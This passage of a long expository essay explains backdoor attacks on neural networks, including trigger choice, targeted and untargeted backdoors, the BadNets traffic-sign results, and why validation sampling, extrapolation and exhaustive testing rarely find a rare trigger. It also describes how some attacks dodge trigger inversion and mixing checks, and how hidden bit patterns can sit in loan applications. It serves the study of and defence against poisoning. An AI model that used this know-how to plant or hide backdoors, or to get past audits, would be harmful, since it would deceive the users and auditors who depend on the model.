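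This limits how common the trigger can be. A photograph of a green car is a clean input with a correct label, but the attacker's task requires a different answer. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) concludes that inputs with the feature must be a small subset of all inputs, because otherwise no model can be accurate at both tasks. If one image in 200 shows a green car and the network gets all of them wrong, clean accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. If one in ten does, the loss could be ten points, and the user would probably reject the model.

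The feature can be abstract. The attack in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) targets models that answer questions about pictures, and its trigger is a mismatch between the words and the picture, such as a question that mentions "red" when the curtain in the picture is white. The word "red" does nothing if the picture shows a red bus. When the trigger was a mismatch about objects, the backdoor generally misfired on fewer than 0.5% of inputs whose words matched the picture. But people sometimes misdescribe a picture, so an ordinary user could set off this backdoor by accident.

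### The attacker's choice of answer

*BadNets* defines l(x) as the answer the attacker wants on a triggered input x. This answer must differ from the honest network's, but l can otherwise take several forms.

When the attack has one fixed target, l(x) is the same label t for every triggered input. For example, a face recognition system might identify everyone who wears the chosen glasses as the same employee.

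The attacker may want to affect only one source class, for example by making the network classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs. The formula still works if P(x), which marks the triggered inputs, equals 1 only for stop signs with the sticker. P(x) is then 0 for a warning sign with the same sticker, so a user who happens to put the sticker on one may see nothing unusual. Gu and colleagues call this kind of backdoor a "single target attack", but Nguyen and Tran use that term for a fixed target that applies to every class.

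In all-to-all relabelling, as in the digit study, l(x) depends on the true class. This counts as targeted because the attacker specifies every answer in advance.

In an untargeted backdoor, l can be any function as long as l(x) is wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also describes conventional poisoning as untargeted, but an untargeted backdoor makes the network wrong only on triggered inputs.

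The different aims need different measures. For a targeted backdoor, researchers report the attack success rate. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs from the target class, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers all test images. With ten equally common classes, a perfect network without a backdoor would score 10% on that formula, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Wenger and colleagues, who had ten volunteers, also report 10% for their networks without a backdoor.

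The natural measure of an untargeted backdoor is accuracy on triggered inputs, which the attacker wants to be low. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) instead counts every wrong answer as a success, so its attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. Either figure should be compared with that of a network without a backdoor on the same triggered inputs, because the trigger itself can cause mistakes. A sticker, for example, hides part of a sign, so even a network without a backdoor will make some extra mistakes.

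### The traffic-sign study

Gu and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted backdoors on American road signs. Their network finds the signs in a photograph taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They added the triggers to training images digitally and scaled them to the size of the sign, but could not match the angle at which the camera saw it. They trained two networks for each trigger, one with each kind of backdoor.

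The targeted backdoor was meant to turn stop signs into speed limits. These are the results in per cent, where the first four rows show accuracy on clean signs:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warnings | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
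| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | not measured | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three attacks succeeded on more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The paper describes the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to the honest network's, and the flower network did slightly better. But the bomb network classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. The averages in the table imply that speed limits made up only about 22% of the test signs, so this 12-point loss lowered the average by less than three points. A user who required 85% average accuracy would have accepted all three backdoored networks. If she had required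 80% in every class, she would have rejected the bomb network.

Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell in all three networks, while accuracy on the other two classes fell only slightly or improved. Training a network to read some stop signs as speed limits may blur what it learns about speed limits, but three networks are not much evidence, and Gu and colleagues offer no explanation. The untargeted backdoor, which had no target class, also lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs by about five points.

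To train the untargeted backdoor, they gave each sign with a sticker a randomly chosen wrong label. They report results for the yellow square, again in per cent:

| | Honest, clean signs | Backdoored, clean signs | Honest, signs with sticker | Backdoored, signs with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| Speed limits | 88.3 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 0.8 |
| Warnings | 91.0 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 1.9 |
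| Average | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 1.3 |

(The honest network's accuracy on clean stop signs is 89.7% in one table and 87.8% in the other. The average of 90.0% fits the higher figure, so the lower one is probably a slip.)

The sticker alone lowered the honest network's accuracy by eight points overall and by almost 16 points on speed-limit signs. By Wu and Zhang's measure, an "attack" on the honest network would have succeeded 18% of the time. The backdoor accounts for the other 80.7 points, the difference between the honest network's 82.0% accuracy with the sticker and the backdoored network's 1.3%.

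An accuracy of 1.3% is also far worse than guessing, since a network that picked one of three classes at random would be right about a third of the time. To be wrong this consistently, the network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct answer.

This backdoor reduced clean accuracy more than most in the study. The average was 3.6 points below the 90.0% scored by a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues call this drop marginal, though a user who knew the baseline might disagree.

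### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues then asked what happens if a user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers and trains the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The Swedish signs fall into five classes, so a new five-class output layer replaces the old one, which had three American classes.

A targeted backdoor can hardly survive this in its original form. The user has discarded the weights that linked the sticker to "speed limit", and the label itself no longer exists. Gu and colleagues therefore set the attacker a weaker goal for transfer learning: on triggered inputs, the adapted network should only answer differently from an adapted honest network. They counted the attack as successful if accuracy stayed high on clean signs and was low on signs with the sticker. These are the accuracies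 in per cent:

| Swedish class | Honest, clean | Backdoored, clean | Honest, with sticker | Backdoored, with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

A user who compared the two networks on clean signs would have preferred the backdoored one, which was 2.2 percentage points more accurate. The sticker lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the network without a backdoor. The neurons that had reacted to the sticker in the American network still did so, because retraining had not changed their layers. The new final layers were trained without stickers, so they had not learned to ignore this signal, and it disrupted their answers in ways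 nobody had planned.

The sticker's effect differed a good deal between classes. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost 22.3 points and the honest network only 4.8. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points, but the honest network also lost 17.3, so most of that drop came from the sticker itself rather than the backdoor.

The surviving backdoor in the Swedish network is much weaker than the American original. The Swedish network correctly classifies 61.6% of signs with the sticker, compared with 1.3% for the American network. Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor by scaling up the weights into the sticker neurons. A factor of 20 reduced the Swedish network's accuracy on signs with the sticker to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network on the same signs, and its clean accuracy to 68.3%. A factor of 100 reduced accuracy to 30.8% on signs with the sticker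 and 59.4% on clean signs. Clean accuracy that low would give the user good reason to look for a better network.

### Comparing the two kinds

A targeted backdoor gives the attacker more control. To get through a door guarded by face recognition, an intruder must be recognised as somebody with access, and a random wrong name will usually not work. The network must also be confident in its wrong answer if, as Chen and colleagues assumed, the system accepts a face only when the network gives its answer a probability above 0.85. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls targeted attacks more malicious for this reason, and Wu and Zhang describe a purely untargeted backdoor as "self-weakening". According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), researchers have also studied targeted backdoors the most.

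Still, any wrong answer is enough for some attackers. Someone on a watch list only needs the network to fail to recognise them, and a saboteur may only want a rival's product to fail. An untargeted backdoor also suits an attacker who does not know which classes the final network will have, as with the Swedish signs.

Errors from a backdoor with one fixed target all land in the same class. Untargeted errors often cluster too, though one would expect them to scatter. Wu and Zhang tested an earlier untargeted attack, which trains the network to move away from the correct label on triggered images. Out of 1,000 triggered images from one class, 890 ended up in a single other class. The network had learned to assign most of the images to the nearest wrong class, so an attack designed to be untargeted behaved almost like a targeted one.

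To measure the scatter, Wu and Zhang use what they call a dispersibility score. If there are n possible labels and pⱼ is the share of successful attacks that end in class j, the score is

1 − √( [(p₁ − 1/n)² + … + (pₙ − 1/n)²] / n )

A perfectly even spread scores 1. With ten classes, errors that all go to one class score 0.7, and the earlier attack scored 0.7325. Pooling images from every class can make the score misleading, because all-to-all relabelling of ten equally common classes would score 1 even though anyone who knows the rule can predict each error. The score is more informative for one true class at a time, as in the test with 1,000 images.

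Wu and Zhang's own attack trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the wrong classes and stops it from becoming too confident in any of them. On small photographs in ten classes, 99.79% of triggered images got a wrong label, the dispersibility score was 0.927, and clean accuracy was 93.49%, compared with 93.91% without the attack. They present the attack as the first untargeted backdoor that the attacker can control. They also claim that every earlier backdoor except the one they tested was targeted, but the traffic-sign study had used random labels eight years before.

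A failure is easier to mistake for an ordinary error when it doesn't repeat in the same way. An engineer may blame the light if a camera reads one stop sign as a speed limit, but she has a pattern to investigate if it confidently makes the same error at every stop sign with a yellow sticker. If the camera reads some of those signs as warnings and others as speed limits, the errors are harder to connect, and each may look like bad luck. The Swedish network's backdoor is even harder to detect, because the network reads most signs with the sticker correctly, and a network without a backdoor also loses some accuracy on them. One variant of Wu and Zhang's attack confines the errors to a few classes close to the true one, which are presumably the mistakes that a network without a backdoor would make too. On the same small photographs, this variant succeeded more than 99.7% of the time with only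 two permitted wrong classes.

For a defender, the most useful pattern in a fixed-target backdoor is that one small change sends inputs from every class to the same label. Trigger inversion searches for such a change. Another check mixes a suspicious image with random clean ones. The network's prediction changes if the image is ordinary, but stays at the attacker's label if the image contains a trigger patch that survives the mixing. A backdoor limited to one source class is harder to detect with these methods, because the trigger changes predictions only for that class. All-to-all relabelling has no single target label, although its errors follow a strict rule within each class.

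When an untargeted backdoor scatters its errors well, triggered inputs no longer share a target class, and the model no longer gives them a consistent answer. Wu and Zhang report that their attack got past both trigger inversion and the mixing check. But their experiment changed two things at once, because their trigger is also a faint pattern that covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next. They attribute the failure of trigger inversion to the trigger's complexity, so that failure is little evidence about the effect of untargeted errors. The failure of the mixing check is better evidence, because that check relies directly on a consistent answer.

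The choice of trigger alone can make these regularities harder to detect, even when the target is fixed. Wenger and colleagues ran trigger inversion on networks backdoored with sunglasses, tattoos, stickers, tape or a bandana as the trigger, each with a single target. It flagged 60% of the networks with dot stickers, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with a bandana. They also found that faces with these objects activated many of the same neurons as clean faces, probably because real objects resemble things the network learned from clean images. But natural objects give the defender an advantage because she can guess them. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to name the trigger of a backdoored network, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's top five guesses included the right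 object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

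## Why a sample of ordinary data misses the trigger

A user who cannot guess the trigger still has her validation set, but its usefulness depends mostly on the trigger probability q, the chance that an input drawn from ordinary data falls in the trigger set. For a white pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark, q is practically zero. For a backdoor that makes a classifier misclassify green cars, q is the share of green cars in the data.

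### The largest possible gap in accuracy

Suppose the backdoored model B and the honest model H give the same answer on every input outside the trigger set S. Each model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all ordinary data and not just over one sample, has two parts:

accuracy = P(correct, and x outside S) + P(correct, and x in S)

The first part is equal for the two models, because they give the same answers there. The second part lies between 0 and q for either model, because only a share q of the inputs is in S. Therefore

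|accuracy(B) − accuracy(H)| ≤ q

The accuracy gap reaches q only if H is right on every input in S and B is wrong on every one. If H is 99.5% accurate and q is one in a million, B's true accuracy is at least 99.4999%.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that if nobody can tell a backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor, the two must be about equally accurate, so the inputs that activate the backdoor must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data.

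In practice B and H also differ a little outside S, because training on poisoned examples changes some other answers. If they disagree outside S on a share r of ordinary inputs, the bound becomes q + r. In the digit study, practically the whole difference came from these disagreements, because no clean image contained the trigger.

### How many inputs it takes to meet the trigger

Nobody can measure an accuracy gap of one in a million on an ordinary test set, so the user's better hope is that the set happens to contain a triggered input. One random input lies outside the trigger set with probability 1 − q. If she draws n inputs independently, they all lie outside it with probability

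(1 − q)ⁿ

To meet at least one triggered input with confidence 1 − δ, she needs this probability to be no more than δ. For small q, that takes about

n = ln(1/δ) / q

inputs. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so she needs about 3/q. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula for tests of AI systems in general and works it out for a q of one in 1,000. The first triggered input then takes 1,000 draws on average, and the user needs 2,996 draws for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%.

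Rarer triggers quickly put the necessary sample out of reach:

| Trigger probability q | Chance of a triggered input among 10,000 | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

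The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For a trigger with a q of one in a million, the user would need about 43 times as many images as the whole collection, all correctly labeled.

Solving the same formula for q gives what statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A set of 10,000 images with no triggered image among them rules out a trigger rate q above roughly one in 3,300, but any lower rate remains possible. The rule assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten thousand frames from a few drives through one town show the same signs repeatedly, so they provide far less evidence than 10,000 separate photographs.

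### One triggered input among the errors

The rule of three also assumes that the user would recognise a triggered input if she had one. Suppose one of her 10,000 images does carry the trigger. An honest model with an accuracy of 99.5%, like the digit classifier in *BadNets*, gets about 50 of the images wrong anyway. The number of errors varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of

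√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7

or 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. Two people who tested the same honest model on different samples might easily count 43 errors and 57. The triggered image raises the expected count from 50 to 51.

Detecting the backdoor from accuracy alone would take a much larger sample than encountering the trigger once. If a fraction q of images carry the trigger, the sample needed to encounter it grows with 1/q. The sample needed to detect the gap in accuracy grows with 1/q², because sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a gap of one in a million to equal two standard deviations, a tester would need about 20 billion labelled images. She would also need to know a clean model's accuracy to within a millionth for comparison.

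She would do better to look at the errors one by one. Going through 50 images takes a few minutes, and a yellow square on one of them would stand out, though a faint overlay would not. A single misclassified green car would also look like an ordinary error.

If the system's behaviour is partly random, even a known trigger is hard to confirm. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers an auditor who has M candidate triggers, at most one of which has any effect, and can observe only the system's individual actions. The number of observations she needs is proportional to M/β, where β measures how much the trigger changes the distribution of actions. If the trigger only makes a bad action somewhat more likely, β is small, and one bad action after a candidate trigger is weak evidence that the trigger works.

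### The attacker chooses the inputs

Many products would be acceptable with a fault that affects one input in a million. A backdoor whose trigger appears in the same share q of ordinary inputs is far more dangerous, because the attacker supplies the triggered inputs. Validation accuracy estimates an average that weights each kind of input by its frequency in ordinary data. The attacker's inputs do not follow that distribution, and the average puts almost no limit on the model's error rate on them. If a model is wrong on a share e of all ordinary inputs, its error rate on triggered inputs can be as high as e/q, or 100% if that is lower. A model with an overall error rate of 0.5% could therefore be wrong on every input in any group that makes up 0.5% or less of the data.

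In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank gets a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. In a simplified version, the classifier approves every application in which 20 binary digits, taken from the least significant parts of the application's numbers, match a secret pattern. If those digits are effectively random in genuine applications, q is 1/2²⁰, or just under one in a million. A bank that tests 10,000 applications then has about a 1% chance of including a match. If it handles 50,000 applications a year, it can expect an accidental match about once in 21 years, and that applicant may deserve the loan anyway. But if the provider sells its "profile-cleaning" service to 500 of the year's applicants, one application in 100 matches the pattern, about 10,000 times the rate expected in the bank's test data.

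Srivastava turns this into a theorem by giving the trigger two probabilities, q in testing and a larger one, here called d, in use. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on triggered inputs. With probability (1 − q)ⁿ the test contains no triggered input, and the user then sees the same results whichever model she has. Any estimate she makes of the risk in use must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for the worse of the two cases the expected error is at least

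(d · L / 4) · (1 − q)ⁿ

where L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggered inputs and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker supplies all the inputs and the model fails on every one, d and L are both 1. With 10,000 test inputs and a q of one in a million, the bound is then about 0.25. However cleverly the user analyses her results, her estimate of the risk will be off by an average of 25 percentage points or more in one of the two cases.

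The mismatch can arise without an attacker. In another of Srivastava's examples, the makers of a self-driving car test it on very few snowy roads, and someone then drives it only in a snowy region. The same paper also shows that if the trigger set is scattered at random over the possible inputs and nobody knows where it lies, inputs in use fall into it, on average, no more often than test inputs do. A small q therefore protects the user against bad luck, but not against someone who knows the trigger.

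She could try to imitate that person by adding guessed triggers to her own images. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) analyses this strategy for a tester who knows the attacker's label. The arithmetic has the same form: if a share ρ of the candidate triggers works, k random guesses all fail with probability (1 − ρ)ᵏ. She must also test each guess on several images, to tell a working trigger from a pattern that occasionally confuses the model. Suppose one candidate in a million works, and works at least 75% of the time, while each of the others produces the attacker's label at most 25% of the time. By Hwang and Seok's formula, she would need to test about 3.7 million candidates on 157 images each, or almost 580 million queries, to reach 95% confidence.

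That number is enough for a tester who guesses blindly, but one who uses earlier answers to choose later guesses may need fewer. Hwang and Seok construct one set of possible models where the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, and another where it grows in direct proportion to the size.

### What clean data can still reveal

Some backdoors do show up in clean data, either because training damaged other behaviour or because the trigger is not rare enough.

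Damage may be concentrated in one class, as in the road-sign network that lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs but less than three on average. If a class makes up a share c of the data, an overall loss of g that falls entirely on that class is a loss of g/c within it. Checking each class separately makes this damage easier to see, but each result is noisier because it rests on fewer examples. With 100 test signs in a class and an accuracy of about 88%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 3.2 points, so a 12-point loss stands out. With ten signs it is about 10 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

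A user can detect a naturally occurring trigger if it is common enough in her validation data. If one image in 200 shows a green car, a validation set of 10,000 images contains about 50 green cars. A backdoor that makes the network misclassify all of them roughly doubles the 50 errors she would expect at 99.5% accuracy, an increase of seven standard deviations. Even if she did not know what accuracy to expect, she could notice that half the errors are green cars with the same wrong label. If only one image in 10,000 shows a green car, the set contains about one example, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

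A user with an honest model could also compare the two models' accuracies. These are the accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, for all the pairs of networks that Qiu and colleagues trained:

| Network | Objects, clean version | Objects, backdoored | Road signs, clean version | Road signs, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.70 | 92.70 | 98.84 | 98.95 |
| ResNet101 | 95.08 | 95.01 | 99.02 | 98.47 |
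| Inceptionv4 | 93.15 | 93.24 | 99.07 | 98.69 |
| ResNeXt152 | 95.48 | 95.31 | 99.26 | 98.90 |

On the 10,000 object images, all four differences in accuracy are within sampling noise. On the 12,630 road signs, three of the backdoored networks were between 0.36 and 0.55 percentage points less accurate than the clean version. Sampling noise in these differences should be no more than about 0.14 points, so the losses are probably real. Qiu and colleagues describe the two versions as having almost the same accuracy, and a user would hardly object to 98.47% unless she had the clean version to compare it with, which would give her some grounds for suspicion. But two training runs without a backdoor also differ somewhat, because they start from different random weights, and one network of each kind is too few to tell how much of the loss the backdoor caused.

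She could learn more by comparing the two models' answers image by image. This needs no labels, so she could run both models on millions of unlabelled images. If B and H differed only on the trigger set, every image they disagreed on would be a triggered input. But honest models also disagree with one another. If two honest models disagreed on 1% of images, a comparison on 3 million images would produce about 30,000 ordinary disagreements, and a trigger with a q of one in a million would add about three more.

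Few users have a backdoor-free model of the same kind to compare against, and a simpler model that a user trained herself is a poor substitute. If her model is 95% accurate and the provider's is 99.5% accurate, the two must disagree on at least 450 of 10,000 images.

### Estimating behaviour that nobody has observed

People often estimate the probability of events they have never seen. For example, engineers design dams for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years by fitting a curve to a century of flood records and extending it to larger floods. Perhaps a user could extrapolate from a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs in the same way.

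Software engineers considered this idea long before backdoors in neural networks were a concern. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined programs whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so observing one failure would take over a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000.

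They then examined a shortcut in which engineers record the failure rate after each bug fix and extend the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where programmers tend to make the same mistakes and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often. Engineers could test that system for 100 years and have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then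 conclude that the versions fail independently and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

Extrapolation can work over shorter distances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how often language models will do something harmful, such as explain how to make a dangerous chemical. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so each query has some probability p of producing the harmful output, and p is often small but above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. Jones and colleagues convert p into a score,

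ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. A line fitted to the ten highest scores in a test can therefore be extended to forecast the risk among a larger number of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

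This method requires the riskiest queries to be extreme members of the same population as the others. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they do not study people who adapt their queries to the model. If a backdoored model is tested without the trigger, the ten highest scores all belong to clean queries. The line fitted to those scores describes how p varies among clean queries and is unaffected by triggered queries, for which p may be close to 1. Any estimate that uses only the model's outputs has the same problem. If B and H give the same outputs outside the trigger set and the sample misses that set, the estimate is the same for both models.

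The internal numbers of B and H do differ, so an estimate based on those might work better. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared both kinds of estimate on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities, then limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

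Some of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to favour those likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times more common, that input counts for only a thousandth as much in the estimate. This can be very efficient, but it still has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the same methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest outputs, the methods often found no such input and gave an estimate of exactly zero.

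Wu and Hilton's other approach can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Its main version records the model's activations, the internal numbers just before the output, on ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this could make about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method beat plain random sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates the probability of the rarest outputs, probably because the two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

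Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It estimates what share of activations passes a first threshold, then what share of those passes a second, and so on, and multiplies the shares. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was usually more accurate than the method of recombined parts, though its errors varied more from one output to another. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not guaranteed bounds, partly because some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

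Neither study involved a planted backdoor, which would be harder to find, partly because its output is usually an ordinary label. A digit classifier labels about a tenth of clean images as 0 whether or not it has a backdoor, so the user has no rare output whose probability she could estimate. Estimation is more promising if she can name something that a model without a backdoor would never do. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for catastrophic actions under a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might later receive.

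The activations may also contain no trace of the trigger. In the toy network described earlier, the unit that detects a white corner pixel outputs zero on every clean image, so recombining activations from clean images can only produce more zeros for that unit. A curve fitted to those zeros gives the user no reason to try 0.5, where the backdoor takes effect.

If a detector responds slightly to ordinary inputs, a user can use those responses to estimate how often such inputs will trigger it fully, but even a correct estimate may not help. Suppose clean images vary along the direction of the trigger in a bell curve, and the trigger shifts an image by ten standard deviations. The user would correctly estimate from the fitted curve that fewer than one ordinary image in 10²³ lies that far out, but could not estimate from it how often an attacker will add the trigger. An attacker can also train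 away partial responses, as Nguyen and Tran did when they taught their network to give correct labels to images with the wrong warps.

Wu and Hilton give an example in which the probability of an output can be estimated even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. Their model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard scrambled code of 256 binary digits. Treating the output as random gives any chosen code an estimated probability of 1/2²⁵⁶. This estimate depends on knowing what the model computes, and a sample of its inputs and outputs would not improve it. To do the same for a backdoored classifier, a user would have to work out from the weights that some part of the network responds to a pattern absent from all her data.

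## Why all inputs cannot be tested

A user who ran the model on every possible input would not need to sample and extrapolate. This is possible in principle because a computer can store only finitely many different images or texts.

### Counting the inputs

An image with W × H pixels, C colour channels and D possible levels for each value has

D^(W·H·C)

possible versions. The standard handwritten digits have 28 × 28 grey pixels with 256 levels each, which makes 256⁷⁸⁴ or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of those.

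Each extra grey pixel multiplies the number of possible images by 256, and each extra colour pixel multiplies it by about 16.8 million. A computer that classified a billion images a second would need 38 million years to classify every ten-pixel grey image and 9.8 billion years to classify every eleven-pixel one. The number of possible texts grows in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, which is roughly the length of a paragraph.

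Most of these images are noise, but excluding the noise still leaves too many to test. If each pixel in one picture of a 7 can either stay the same or become one level brighter, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, pictures that all look like the same 7. An attacker can hide a trigger in such small differences, as in the last digits of the loan applications.

A few well-chosen inputs can be enough when the possible functions are limited, just as two points determine a straight line. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows how easily this fails for circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. If a tester knows that a circuit has at most s gates, then for some functions she can prove that it computes the intended function with a manageable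 number of labelled examples. If it might have one more gate, she needs at least 2ᵗ examples for every function, where t can be as large as the number of input bits.

The extra gate can recognise one pattern in t of the input bits and override the output when that pattern appears. There are 2ᵗ possible patterns and so 2ᵗ such backdoored circuits, each agreeing with the intended function on all inputs without its own pattern. A test input contains only one of the patterns, so it exposes at most one of the circuits. If the secret pattern in a loan classifier is 20 bits long, the tester would need over a million applications, one for each possible pattern. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same bound for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. There, the backdoor uses one extra attention head and six extra coordinates in the internal representation.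 Their bounds apply to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, and someone who can read the circuit might notice the extra gate.

### Counting the triggers

A tester who suspects a fixed trigger does not need every image. Instead of guessing triggers at random, she can try every candidate on a small set of ordinary images. Suppose she uses 100 images per candidate and her computer classifies a million images a second, so that it gets through 10,000 candidates a second:

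| Trigger | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, any place and shade, 28 × 28 grey image | 200,704 | 20 seconds |
| 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels, any place | 346,112 | 35 seconds |
| One pixel, any place and colour, 32 × 32 colour image | 17 billion | 20 days |
| Two pixels, any places and shades, 28 × 28 grey image | 20 billion | 23 days |
| 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels, one known place | 2⁷², or 4.7 × 10²¹ | 15 billion years |
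| 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels, any place | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 trillion years |
| Pattern over the whole 28 × 28 grey image | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | out of reach |

A tester can rule out every single-pixel trigger that works on most images in less than a minute on the digit classifier. She can also rule out every small black-and-white patch in 35 seconds, but allowing 256 shades instead of two increases that time to 10 trillion years. Exhaustive testing is therefore feasible only when the family of possible triggers is small, and an attacker can choose a trigger from a much larger family.

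Limiting the test to 16 shades per pixel would leave 16⁹, or about 69 billion, possible nine-pixel patches at one position, which would take 80 days to check. This would find the trigger if the network also reacts to patches close to the attacker's. Some triggers take too many forms to list usefully. A green car used as a trigger can appear in endless sizes, angles and lighting conditions, and some attacks use a generator that draws a new pattern for every image, so there is no fixed pattern to test for.

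### One patch for every input

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes the tester's question as a logical formula. Choose the pixels that the patch will cover, a finite list of values that each may take, a set A of inputs and a class j. The question is whether

∃τ ∀x ∈ A: N(x with patch τ) = j

In words, is there a patch τ that makes the network N assign every input in A to class j when placed over those pixels? The order ∃τ ∀x matters because a backdoor of this kind needs a single patch that works on all the inputs. The reverse order, ∀x ∃τ, would allow a different alteration for each input, as with adversarial examples.

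The formula describes real backdoors only roughly. It does not require good accuracy on clean data, so a network that always outputs j satisfies it. It also requires the backdoor to work on every input in A. If A contains all possible images, a backdoor that works on 99.9% of ordinary photographs will probably fail this condition, because some unusual arrangement of the other pixels will outweigh the patch.

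### How hard the question is in the worst case

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with their size. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube.

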